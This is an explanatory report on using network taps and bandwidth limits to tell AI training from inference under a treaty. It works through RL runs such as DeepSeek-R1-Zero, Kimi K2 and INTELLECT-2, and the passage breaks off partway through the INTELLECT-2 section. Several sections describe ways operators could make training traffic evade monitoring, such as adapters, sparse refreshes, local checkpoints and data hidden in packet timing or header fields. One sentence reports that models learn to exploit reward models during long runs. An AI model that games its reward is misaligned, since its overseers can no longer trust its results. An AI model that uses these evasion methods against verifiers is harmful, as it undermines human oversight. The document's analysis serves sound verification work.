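# Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and the line between AI training and inference in treaty verification

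## Training, inference and what a network tap records

The behavior of a large AI model depends on billions or trillions of stored numbers, called weights. Data centers do two main kinds of work with these models, training and inference. Training changes the weights. Inference runs the model with its weights fixed, to answer a question, write code or draw a picture. Many proposals for an international limit on AI would restrict training but not inference, so that governments could slow the arrival of more powerful models without switching off the ones people already use. Inspectors would then need a way to tell from outside whether a data center is doing training or inference. One much-discussed idea is to monitor network traffic, because training a large model moves enormous volumes of data between groups of chips and inference moves very little. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data,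 two methods developers now use to improve models, complicate this idea because most of the computing they require is inference.

### Weights, gradients and copies

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next one. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a very large body of text, and the training software compares its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows. The software uses the error to calculate a gradient, which shows how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the next batch of text. Post-training is everything after pretraining that changes the weights, such as fine-tuning on a few thousand model answers.

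Inference uses only the first step of this procedure. The model takes a prompt, predicts a token, appends it to the text and predicts again until the answer is complete. There is no comparison or gradient, and the weights do not change.

Large models don't fit on one chip, either for training or for inference. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, has 671 billion weights, which take up about 1.34 TB at two bytes each. A chip with 80 GB of memory would hold roughly a seventeenth of that. Operators therefore split the model across a group of closely connected servers, whose chips exchange intermediate results for every token they process. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, DeepSeek's own serving setup uses four servers for each unit that reads prompts and eighteen for each unit that writes replies, with eight chips per server. This traffic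 within a single copy of the model is heavy in both training and inference, so its volume alone is a poor way to tell them apart.

The difference appears between copies. To finish a training run in months and not decades, developers run many copies of the model side by side, each on its own server group and each working on different text. All the copies have to finish a step with identical weights. Otherwise they would drift apart into separate models, each of which had learned from only a fraction of the text. So before every update the copies pool their gradients. With N copies the simplest version of the update is

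$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \cdot \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_N}{N}$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $g_i$ for the gradient that copy $i$ computed, and $\eta$ for a small number that sets the size of the step. (Real training runs use more elaborate rules, but these also start from the pooled gradient.) Each $g_i$ contains one number per weight. The exchange is therefore about as large as the model itself, and it recurs at every step. Engineers call it gradient synchronization.

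A company that serves a model to customers also runs many copies, but the answer one copy gives does not affect the answers the others give. Cutting every cable between the copies would not stop the service, as long as each copy stayed connected to customers.

### How large the gap is

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, put numbers on this for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. They did the work under the supervision of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. For training, they count two bytes per weight:

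- 671 billion × 2 bytes = 1.342 TB of gradients per step, which a server group both sends and receives.
- At ten seconds per step, that is just over 260 GB per second, which they round to 100 GB per second.

For inference, they take a group of 72 chips, each producing 10,000 tokens per second, with two bytes for each token:

- 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB per second, which they round to 1 MB per second.

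The rounded figures differ by a factor of 100,000. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the estimates imprecise, and some of the inputs could vary considerably. For example, ten seconds is only a plausible order of magnitude for a step, and at a hundred seconds the training traffic would fall tenfold.

The inference figure probably overstates the number of tokens per second and understates the number of bytes per token. Cankaya extrapolates from DeepSeek's published figures for its own service to 385,000 output tokens per second for 256 chips of an older type, or about 1,500 per chip. But a commercial service that streams its answers wraps each token in a line of labels (a request number, a timestamp, the model's name), and Cankaya's example takes 228 characters to deliver the single word "Hello". At 250 bytes per token, the same 72 chips would emit 180 MB per second, and the gap to training would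 shrink from a factor of 100,000 to about 1,500. That still leaves plenty of room for a limit, but whoever sets it has to know which format crosses the cable, because a cap that fits bare tokens would be too low for a service that streams wrapped ones.

Inference can also produce heavy traffic. A server group has to load the model's weights before it can answer requests, so more than a terabyte arrives in one burst. The burst is similar in size to the traffic of a training step, but it goes in only one direction and does not repeat every few seconds. Operators who use separate servers for reading prompts and writing replies also have to send the stored intermediate results of each prompt (the KV cache) from one set to the other. A verifier who drew the boundary between those two sets would see heavy traffic even from an operator who complied with the treaty, so the boundary has to enclose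 all the servers that work on the same request.

The arithmetic also belongs to one kind of training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list among the drawbacks of their method that the gap holds mainly for pretraining in which all the weights change. Developers can train a small fraction of the weights, or let the copies work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges, and both reduce the traffic. (Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the second trick themselves, in an experiment on two servers.)

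### What a tap records, and where

A network tap copies or measures the traffic on a cable. On optical fiber, it can be a simple splitter that diverts 5 or 10 percent of the light to a monitor and lets the rest pass. A tap on copper cable instead has to read the electrical signal and retransmit it.

Even when a network tap cannot read the content of traffic, it records the volume, timing and direction, and usually which machine sent data to which. These measurements give some evidence of what the traffic is. Gradients go out and come back in similar amounts, at regular intervals, between server groups, while customer traffic rises and falls with demand and connects a server group with the outside world. If the content is readable, the tap can also record prompts and replies, or the numerical arrays that chips exchange. A cap on the data rate between groups of chips, known as an interconnect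 limit, relies only on volume and rate, so it is cheaper and less intrusive than a tap that captures content, but also less informative.

What a network tap records depends largely on where it sits. Cankaya goes through the possible locations in a data center made of 256-chip units and gives a rough cost for each.

| Where the tap sits | What crosses that point | Practical difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
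| The building's edge | Prompts, replies, administrators' commands | Under 1 Gb/s per unit; full capture for less than 0.01% of the data center's cost |
| The storage network | Training data, weights on loading, saved versions of a model | Full fingerprinting looks feasible for under 1% of the cost |
| Between server groups | Gradients, in large-scale training | Up to about 205 Tb/s per unit; random samples only, for about 0.2% of the cost |
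| Inside a rack | Intermediate results within one copy of the model | Mostly copper; needs the chip or switch maker's help and at least a year before manufacturing |

The cheapest place for a tap is the edge of the cluster. In principle, a tap there also records everything relevant, because every instruction to the chips and every result has to pass through that point. But it can't tell training from inference by whether the chips are exchanging gradients or tokens, because gradients from a secret training run never leave the building, and the finished weights need to leave at most once. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap designed for this position and acknowledges that it would not directly stop a hidden workload. The tap is meant to stop the workload's results from getting out. To detect or restrict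 gradient synchronization itself, the verifier needs a tap or a traffic limit between server groups.

Even a tap between groups of chips can miss a training run. Some of Google's chip clusters join more than 9,000 chips into one tightly connected pod, and Cankaya notes that a whole frontier training run could finish inside a single pod without sending traffic past a tap between pods. Nvidia hardware is moving in the same direction, with more and more chips sharing one copper-wired rack. Because groups have no fixed size, a rule that relies on taps between them has to say how many chips a group may contain.

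Whether a tap can read the content depends on encryption. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a survey mostly by RAND Corporation researchers, that taps are useful only if the data between chips is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. That is right for taps that compare traffic with declared workloads, but a tap can still record the volume and timing of encrypted traffic. It is less clear how much traffic operators encrypt today. According to Cankaya's research note, companies usually decrypt customers' connections at sites elsewhere, so traffic at the facility's boundary is often already unencrypted. Cankaya and colleagues, writing a couple of months later, assume that it arrives encrypted and place their device just behind the gateway that decrypts it. Practice presumably differs between companies. Inside the building, Google's,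 Amazon's and AMD's chips do not encrypt their chip-to-chip links, according to Cankaya, while Nvidia is moving toward a design in which even the operator cannot recover the keys.

The verifier does not need a copy of the traffic that passes through the tap. No operator would give one to a rival government, because prompts contain customers' secrets and the traffic inside the building contains the company's own. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the tap computes a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes and that cannot be used to reconstruct the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and a second splitter on the outgoing fiber lets the operator check every bit that leaves. The operator keeps the original data. The verifier can later pick records at random and have a secured computer rerun them on the declared model, which is the model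 the operator has said it is running. This procedure is called recomputation.

These methods exist only as designs and small pilots. Baker and colleagues expect that verification with chips, taps and sensors will remain possible to circumvent until a good deal of research and building is done. An operator can try to hide data in the exact timing of packets or in unused header fields, so the tap has to scrub both as it forwards the traffic.

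### Why states would want to check

A limit on training is attractive because training is large and correlates with what governments worry about. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier verification paper gives the usual reasoning that the most capable models tend to be those trained at the largest scale, so the amount of computation is a useful but imperfect measure of capability. Limits therefore often take the form of a total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on a chip. (MIRI is not neutral on the policy. It holds that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth.) But most chips that run models can also train them, and a rival has little reason to trust an operator's assurance that the chips only serve customers.

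Rivalry between states makes verification necessary. A state that holds back while a rival secretly continues gives up an advantage and may not reduce the danger, since the rival can still build the risky system. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President JD Vance, who said in 2025 that he did not know whether he would support a pause, because China might not pause too. Baker and colleagues compare the situation to nuclear arms control, where adversaries accepted limits once each could inspect the other.

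On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta a day later, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories asked for tools that would make a limit possible, but did not ask for a limit on training or any other particular limit.

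Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of claims that a government might want a rival to prove. The first is that certain chips are doing only inference, not training. Amodo is a hardware firm building a pilot with taps on a rack of Nvidia chips, so it has a commercial interest in verification. Diplomacy has also advanced a little. The United States and China now have a formal AI dialogue and are working on an emergency channel for incidents. Brookings held an online event on these efforts in November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published the next day, argues that being able to check on each other could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate.

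*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, argues for starting with human inspectors rather than network equipment. The inspectors would have access to the companies' offices, messages, code and job logs. They could read what a job is for instead of inferring it from network traffic, which is an advantage if training and inference are hard to tell apart in that traffic. The drawback is that each government's inspectors would see nearly everything inside the other's companies. The commentary plays this down, arguing that states can already steal most of those secrets. That may be true, but a government that believes it might still refuse to grant official access.

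Cankaya, who supports network taps, also expects in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that aggregate measures, such as a model's total training FLOP or the shares of computing that go to training and inference, will be too coarse to catch covert development. The paper instead proposes capturing evidence of every individual run of the model. This would demand much more than a bandwidth cap, and the choice between them depends partly on how much a verifier can still learn from the split between training and inference.

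### What blurs the split

Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take far more computing than updating the weights.

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates and that developers then use to train that model or another. Generating it is entirely inference, and the training can happen months later in a different building.

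Proposals address this only partly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that interconnect limits may not be effective against reinforcement learning, but leave the analysis to others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from an agreement that permits inference on existing models and bars large-scale training. It also considers a limit on AI-generated training data, which inspectors might enforce by running AI-text detectors on a company's training data. The July letter's concern, models that do AI research on their own, makes training and inference even harder to separate, because such models spend most of their time writing and running code, and writing code is also inference.

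The question of definition is whether a rule that limits "training" still restrains anyone if an operator can do most of the work of improving a model without breaking the rule. The question of evidence is which features of the traffic still indicate capability-building computation, meaning any computation, training or inference, whose result makes a model more capable, if gradient traffic shrinks to a small part of the job. Answering one question does not guarantee an answer to the other. A treaty could easily define training to include generating synthetic data, but a tap on the servers generating it would still record a low-volume stream of tokens, much like the stream that goes to paying customers. The verifier might have nothing to go on except where the tokens went next.

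## A reinforcement learning run inside one data center: DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference in one job. DeepSeek-R1 is a useful example of how they fit together because its developer published most of the settings. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which also appeared in Nature with a long supplement, describes two models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a pretrained model and improved through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek-R1 went through several more stages, including some fine-tuning on fixed examples. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, or roughly 101,000 and 41,000 chip-hours.

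The other well-documented case is Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. Moonshot's engineers described in detail the weight refresh, the step that sends newly trained weights to the machines generating rollouts.

### One round of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In each round of R1-Zero's training, the model wrote 8,192 rollouts, or attempts at problems, and the training software then used them for 16 weight updates of 512 attempts each. The run made 10,400 updates in 198 hours, which works out to 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. The phases of a round ran one after another on the same chips. When one phase finished, the software moved its model out of chip memory to make room for the next.

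A round starts when a scheduler sends 512 problems to the copies of the model. The math problems average 122 tokens and the logic problems about 420, so at two bytes per token the whole set is under 1 MB.

The copies then write 16 attempts at each problem. DeepSeek capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and at 65,536 after that. This phase is ordinary inference, and the copies output text. DeepSeek later collected about 800,000 fine-tuning examples, many of them R1 outputs, and the coding examples averaged 7,436 tokens. At a similar length of 8,000 tokens per attempt, a round produces 65 million tokens, or 131 MB at two bytes per token. The trainer also needs the probability the model gave each token, which adds perhaps four bytes per token and brings the total to about 0.4 GB.

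Some developers send much more data back to the trainer. R1 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Tiny numerical differences can make the inference and training software pick different experts for the same token, which adds noise to the learning. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), about a coding model that Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, describes a fix in which the inference engine returns its choice of experts for every token at every mixture-of-experts layer, and the trainer reuses it. In a model with 60 such layers and eight experts chosen per layer, that is 480 numbers per token. At one byte each, R1-Zero's round would grow from 0.4 GB to about 30 GB.

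Reward scoring comes next. For math, a program compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives 1 or 0. For programming problems, it compiles the code and runs it against test cases. Scoring needs no AI chips, but it is slow, so DeepSeek overlaps it with the phases that need them. The scoring machines receive the text of the attempts and send back 8,192 scores, which total about 33 KB.

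Scoring can also be inference. For general requests such as creative writing, no program can tell a good reply from a bad one, so DeepSeek trained reward models, with the same architecture as R1, to read a reply and output a score. DeepSeek did not use reward models for R1-Zero because it found that models learn to exploit them during long runs. In R1's last reinforcement learning stage, only the final 400 of 1,700 updates used preference-based scores. A separate pass, which also changes no weights, runs an older version of the model, called the reference model, over each attempt to measure how far the new model has drifted.

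The software then turns scores into a learning signal by comparing the 16 attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$. Suppose four attempts are right and twelve wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing, although generating the attempts cost just as much.

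From here on the network traffic is that of ordinary training. At two bytes per weight, the 16 gradient exchanges of 1.34 TB make about 21 TB per round in each direction for each copy. (This assumes at least two copies. If one copy filled all 512 chips, the exchange would happen inside it. Some trainers also keep gradients at four bytes per weight, which doubles the figure.)

The round ends with the weight refresh, which sends the new weights to the copies that will generate the next rollouts. This transfers another 1.34 TB per copy at two bytes per weight, or half that if the copies run at one byte.

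| Step | What crosses the network | Direction | Approximate size per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 512 problems | Scheduler to rollout copies | Under 1 MB |
| Rollouts | 8,192 attempts and token probabilities | Rollout copies to trainer | 0.4 GB, or 30 GB with expert choices |
| Scoring | Text out, one score per attempt back | Rollout copies to scoring machines, then to trainer | 0.13 GB out, 33 KB back |
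| Gradients | 16 exchanges | Between trainer copies, both ways | 21 TB each way per copy |
| Weight refresh | One full set of weights | Trainer to rollout copies | 1.34 TB per copy |

So a tap between server groups can detect a reinforcement learning run of this kind. The run exchanges gradients less often than pretraining does, but each exchange is as large.

### How much of the work is rollouts

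Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, survey the attempts to make rollouts cheaper. They write the duration of a round as a sum of four phases,

$$T = T_{\text{rollout}} + T_{\text{reward}} + T_{\text{update}} + T_{\text{refresh}}$$

and collect earlier measurements in which rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and, with long outputs, over 90% of the total. Their own measurements came out lower. On a workload modeled on production requests, rollouts took 49% of the time over the first 60 updates, and 58% on a version with longer reasoning.

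Other 2026 measurements fall in the same range. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts take 70% of the time for outputs of up to 16,000 tokens, and that one rollout phase typically lasts 15 to 20 minutes for a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. In *TAILROLL* (2026), rollouts took 1,946 of 3,135 seconds (62%), and a new scheduling method that handles the longest rollouts better cut that to 1,287 of 2,447 seconds (53%). The share therefore depends partly on engineering, and much recent engineering work aims to lower it, but outputs are getting longer, which raises it.

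If rollouts took 70% of each R1-Zero training round, a tap between server groups would record about 13 minutes of little traffic, then 16 gradient exchanges about 20 seconds apart. Hourly averages would blur this pattern, but a record with one-minute resolution would show it clearly.

All of these figures are shares of time. The shares of FLOP are different, which matters a lot for a treaty. Generating a token takes one forward pass through the model, while learning from it takes a forward pass and a backward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the update needs about three times as much as generation. DeepSeek used each attempt in one update, so R1-Zero's rollouts were only about a quarter of the FLOP, even if they took most of the chip time. If the reference model's forward pass also counts as inference, the inference share was two-fifths.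 The shares of time and FLOP differ because chips generating text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for memory, which *SortedRL* also identifies as the main limit on rollout speed.

An operator can shift this balance toward inference by training on only a fraction $f$ of the generated tokens. The ratio of update FLOP to generation FLOP is then about $3f$ to 1, so inference makes up most of the arithmetic once $f$ drops below a third. Discarding problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail would lower $f$. A rule that counts training FLOP would still cover most of a run like R1-Zero's, but it would cover less of a run that generates many attempts and keeps few. A rule that counts chip-hours spent on training would miss most of both runs.

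### Moving a trillion weights

Moonshot runs training and inference for Kimi K2 on the same machines. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a controller that, in each round, has the inference software generate the data, starts the training software, and then has the new weights sent back to the inference software for the next round. The two programs divide the model among the chips in different ways, so the weights can't simply be copied from one program's memory to the other's. Most chips need weights that were last updated on another machine.

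Moonshot AI's *How Kimi K2 Achieves Efficient RL Parameter Updates* describes how its engineers shortened the refresh of the model's weights, which come to about 1 TiB at one byte each. On a large cluster of H800 chips, the refresh at first took up to 10 minutes, largely because the software sent thousands of small pieces one at a time and passed a separate memory reference for each. The engineers cut this to 2 minutes by packing the pieces into fixed-size buffers and sending the next buffer while the inference software was still loading the previous one. They then cut it to about 20 seconds by having every server load its chips from main memory at the same time and removing some delays in the inference software. The network alone, at 100 GiB per second per machine, would allow a refresh in about 10 seconds.

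Moonshot sends every machine the complete set of weights, though each keeps only the part it needs, because this let the engineers leave the training and inference programs almost unchanged. The amount of traffic therefore depends on a software choice as well as on the size of the model. The time a refresh takes depends little on the number of chips, since machines that have received a piece of the weights can pass it on. In Moonshot's tests with its public tool, *checkpoint-engine*, refreshing Kimi K2 took 15.5 seconds on 16 chips and 21.5 seconds on 256.

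Other developers use separate groups of chips for training and rollouts and send the weights directly from one to the other. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes the usual method in open-source software, in which a few training chips gather the weights and broadcast all of them while most of the others wait. For Kimi K2, this took 53 seconds, compared with 7.2 seconds when every training chip sent its own share directly to the chips that needed it. For GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights, the time fell from 58 to 8.5 seconds. Training and inference paused during the transfer.

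*fabric-lib* (2025) reports the fastest published weight transfer. Engineers at Perplexity, an AI search company, moved the weights of Kimi K2 from 256 training chips to 128 inference chips in about 1.2 seconds. Each training chip writes directly into the memory of the inference chips on a schedule computed once at the start, and the inference software does not detect the transfer. Most of the time went to preparing the weights and waiting for slower chips, and only 42 milliseconds of network time did not overlap with the preparation.

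| System | Kimi K2 refresh | Average rate into one copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS, broadcast | 53 s | 19 GB/s |
| Moonshot AI, broadcast, 256 chips | 21.5 s | 51 GB/s |
| LMSYS, direct | 7.2 s | 140 GB/s |
| *fabric-lib*, direct | 1.2 s | 830 GB/s |

The same transfer of about 1 TB can thus run at anywhere from 19 to 830 GB per second. Pretraining a model the size of R1 with ten-second steps needs about 134 GB per second in each direction, which is within that range, so a verifier can't identify a refresh from its rate alone. The one-way flow and the long pauses are better clues, as they are when a model is loaded before it serves customers.

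Developers care about these seconds because idle chips are expensive. Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) report in *WeightBridge* that chips in a production workload at Meta waited for weights for up to 27% of the run. They expect the problem to grow, because mixture-of-experts models have more weights to move for each token they compute, and chip speeds are increasing faster than the speeds of the networks between servers. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on open models trained at the Swiss supercomputing center CSCS, also lists distributing new weights as one of two main bottlenecks at scale.

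The WeightBridge software sends each weight out of the trainer group only once, and the rollout copies then pass pieces among themselves. In its largest test, it sent Kimi K2, which was 2.05 TB at two bytes per weight, to eight rollout copies. About 16 TB therefore arrived at the rollout machines, but only about 2 TB left the trainer machines. A tap that covers only the links between the two groups would record an eighth of the traffic that a tap on the rollout side would.

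### Waiting for the slowest rollout, or not

In a synchronous design like Kimi K2's, the trainer waits for the attempts to finish, and the rollout copies wait for new weights. The attempts always come from recent weights, but the slowest one determines how long each round takes. Attempts differ in length by a factor of ten or more, so many chips sit idle while the longest ones finish. Moonshot reduces this idle time by pausing very long attempts and resuming them in the next round, after the weights have changed.

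In an asynchronous design, rollouts and updates run at the same time on separate chips. The trainer takes whatever attempts have arrived, and the rollout copies load new weights when they become available. Some attempts then come from an older version of the model. Gholipour and colleagues define the lag $k$ of a batch as the number of updates between the weights that wrote it and the weights that learn from it. The usual correction compares the two versions token by token:

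$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that each version gives to the token. If the two models agree, $\rho$ is 1 and nothing changes. If the new model would hardly ever write that token, $\rho$ is near zero and the token counts for little. Large values of $\rho$ make learning unstable, so the software usually caps them.

How much lag is too much? There doesn't seem to be an agreed number, and developers' choices vary widely:

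- R1-Zero's rounds were synchronous, but the software used each round's attempts for 16 updates in a row, so the last batch had a lag of 15.
- *Motif 3* (2026) describes an asynchronous system that throws away any attempt more than one update old, and makes the trainer wait if too few fresh ones are ready.
- In *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the weights can change several times while the model is writing a single attempt. The system checks what fraction of an attempt's tokens is fresh before admitting it to training.
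- *MintAct* (2026), on agents that operate software through its visual interface, sets a fixed interval and refreshes the rollout weights every K updates.

The number of updates is a poor measure of staleness, since 15 tiny updates can change a model less than one large one. R1-Zero's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was only 0.000003. A lag that is harmless in one run might ruin another with a higher learning rate.

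The tolerance for lag matters to a verifier because it determines how often the weights have to move. The run in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) refreshed a model with 235 billion weights after every update, each of which used 1,024 attempts. At two bytes per weight, each refresh is 470 GB, as much as the trainer copies send in one gradient exchange. R1-Zero refreshed once per 16 updates, so its weight traffic per copy was a sixteenth of its gradient traffic. A limit on the data rate between server groups would therefore slow its gradient exchanges much more than its weight refreshes. At 1 GB per second, a refresh would take about 22 minutes, during which an asynchronous system could continue rollouts with older weights. The gradient exchanges of a single round would take six hours.

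Asynchronous designs aren't always faster. Jiang and colleagues tested a model with 30 billion weights on a cluster with fast links and found that the average chip waited 0.14 seconds per refresh in the synchronous mode, but 0.61 seconds when the trainer and the rollout machines both copied the weights through main memory so that computing could continue. They expect overlapping the copying with computing to help when the trainer and the rollout machines are in separate clusters or the network between them is slow.

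How long chips sit waiting also depends on the task. Jiang and colleagues note that training on chat quality or refusals involves short replies of similar length, so little time is lost to waiting. Math and competitive programming produce longer and more uneven attempts. Agent tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large codebase or browsing the web, have long episodes that depend on outside software, and making all the chips wait for the slowest episode wastes especially large amounts of chip time. An operator who trains agents therefore has strong commercial reasons to choose an asynchronous design, even without any wish to avoid inspection.

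### Adapters and partial updates

Developers have two ways to make the refresh much smaller. One is to train an adapter. The original weights stay fixed, and the training software learns a pair of thin matrices whose product adjusts each large one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it has 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 131,000, which is 128 times fewer. Only the adapter has gradients, so the gradient exchange shrinks by the same factor as the refresh. Adapters are therefore the more serious problem for a verifier who relies on traffic volume.

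Adapters also work on very large models. LMSYS (2026) reports a 12-hour run on Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-weight successor to K2, in which reinforcement learning on an adapter raised the score on the AIME 2024 math competition from 43.3% to 76.7%. The trainer and the rollouts shared chips. It is less clear how far adapters can replace full updates in a long frontier run, and a gain on one math test is not enough to tell.

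The other way is to train all the weights but send only the ones that changed. This works because the trainer keeps each weight at high precision, while the rollout copies use a rounded version. In the common two-byte format, values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. A step of 0.000003, the size of R1-Zero's learning rate, moves such a weight to the next rounded value only about once in twenty updates, and larger weights change even less often. Most of the rollout copies' weights therefore stay the same after an update.

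*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) exploits this by sending a list of positions and new values instead of the full weights, which reduces traffic about a hundredfold. The receiving copies are bit-for-bit identical to those from a full refresh. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) achieved the same reduction, cutting a 14 GB refresh to 140 MB without loss. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) applies the idea to agent training and can send the changes either directly between chips or through storage shared between clusters. A hundredfold reduction would shrink R1-Zero's 1.34 TB refresh to about 13 GB, less than the 30 GB its rollouts would take up if they included the expert choices.

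Partial refreshes save less if the operator refreshes rarely, because more weights will have crossed a rounding step in the meantime. The method also doesn't work directly for gradients, because the trainer copies need the small changes that rounding discards. The work that cut 14 GB to 140 MB uses a separate, modified scheme between trainers. It gives the size of ordinary gradients for a model with 32 billion weights as 128 GB per trainer, at four bytes per weight. An operator who uses partial refreshes and ordinary gradient exchange can therefore make the link between trainer and rollout machines look almost idle, while traffic among the trainers stays as heavy as before.

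### Larger models and longer tasks

Systems in 2026 have moved further from R1-Zero's regular rounds. Applied Compute, a company that trains models for customers, used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K3 as a coding agent on a long task. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, report that after 50 steps, which took less than a day, it matched the performance that a model of about 300 billion weights had taken several days to reach. That is at most 29 minutes per step, somewhat longer than R1-Zero's rounds. They also say that larger models generally seem to improve faster on new tasks. If that holds, larger models need fewer updates for the same gain, and the number of gradient exchanges becomes a worse guide to how much a model has learned.

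The rollout copies of Kimi K3 stored most of their weights at about half a byte each. A copy then fits on one server with eight chips, so the refresh is probably between 1.4 and 2.2 TB, compared with 5.6 TB for the trainer's two-byte version. Kimi K3 has four times as many weights as R1, but its refresh is about the same size. Feng and Bertoncini found no extra mismatch between trainer and rollouts from the lower precision, although they suspect that Kimi K3 tolerates it unusually well because fewer than half of the weights it uses for each token are in the low-precision format.

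Long agent tasks add delays unrelated to the network. An agent fixing software writes a command, waits for a virtual machine to run it, and reads the result before continuing. Moonshot's sandbox system for Kimi K2 supports more than 10,000 such environments at once. The company runs many rollouts in parallel to keep the chips busy while individual attempts wait. For Apertus 1.5, the sandboxes that test the model's code run on machines outside the group of AI chips. A tap around those chips would therefore record a steady exchange of short commands and results, the same pattern a commercial coding assistant produces when customers use it.

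Saving copies of the model also causes bursts. A full training checkpoint, which lets the developer resume after a failure, holds the model's weights, a high-precision copy of them, and the optimizer's running averages. For Kimi K3 it comes to about 28 TB, and writing it to shared storage at 5 to 6 GB per second would take 75 to 90 minutes. A tap on the storage network would almost certainly detect this, and a service that only answers customers has no reason to write such a checkpoint. But *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of agent training on a smaller model, describes saving the full 923 GB checkpoint to the training server's own disk, so the data never reached the storage network. This took about 70 seconds, and the only drawback was that the checkpoint could be lost if the server had to be replaced.

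## Reinforcement learning over the public internet: INTELLECT-2

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI generated rollouts and updated weights in the same data center. In spring 2025 Prime Intellect, a startup that pools AI chips across the internet, updated the weights on its own cluster while volunteers around the world generated the rollouts on their own machines. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues call this the first globally distributed reinforcement learning run of a model with 32 billion weights in *INTELLECT-2* (2025). They started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran their experiments over two weeks. More than 800 machines took part, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* (2025).

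### Trainer, volunteers and validators

The trainer ran on a cluster that Prime Intellect controlled, and all the gradients stayed there. A volunteer's machine downloaded the current weights, queried a central server for a training step that still needed attempts, generated some, and uploaded them as files. Volunteers' machines never communicated with one another. They could join or leave at any time because the server kept requesting attempts until it had enough. Separate validator machines checked the files before the trainer used them.

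Each step used 4,096 attempts (16 at each of 256 problems), half as many as an R1-Zero round, to make eight weight updates. A program could score answers to the 285,000 math and coding problems as 1 or 0. Each prompt also gave a target length for the model's reasoning, and a reply that missed it by 1,000 tokens lost 0.3 points. Prime Intellect did one main run with targets of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens and another with targets of 2,000 to 10,000.

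The trainer calculated the token probabilities itself, so the uploads contained little besides text. If replies averaged 6,000 tokens, a full batch came to about 49 MB at two bytes per token. That is all the volunteers' output for one step, apart from attempts the trainer discarded.

### Broadcasting the weights

The weights were much larger, at 62 GB per machine per step. Prime Intellect split each new version into pieces and sent them to relay servers. The volunteers' machines downloaded the pieces from the relays, and could start before a relay had the complete file. Each machine spread its requests over the relays in proportion to their measured speed and reliability, to avoid overloading the fastest one. It then compared a hash of the assembled weights with the trainer's hash. Direct sharing between volunteers would have reduced the load on the relays but revealed the volunteers' internet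 addresses to one another.

A broadcast to all machines took 14 minutes on average, or about 590 megabits (74 MB) per second.

| | Short replies | Long replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcast of new weights | 14 min | 14 min |
| From the end of the broadcast to a full batch of checked attempts | 22 min | 29 min |
| Trainer's time per step | 22 min | 21 min |

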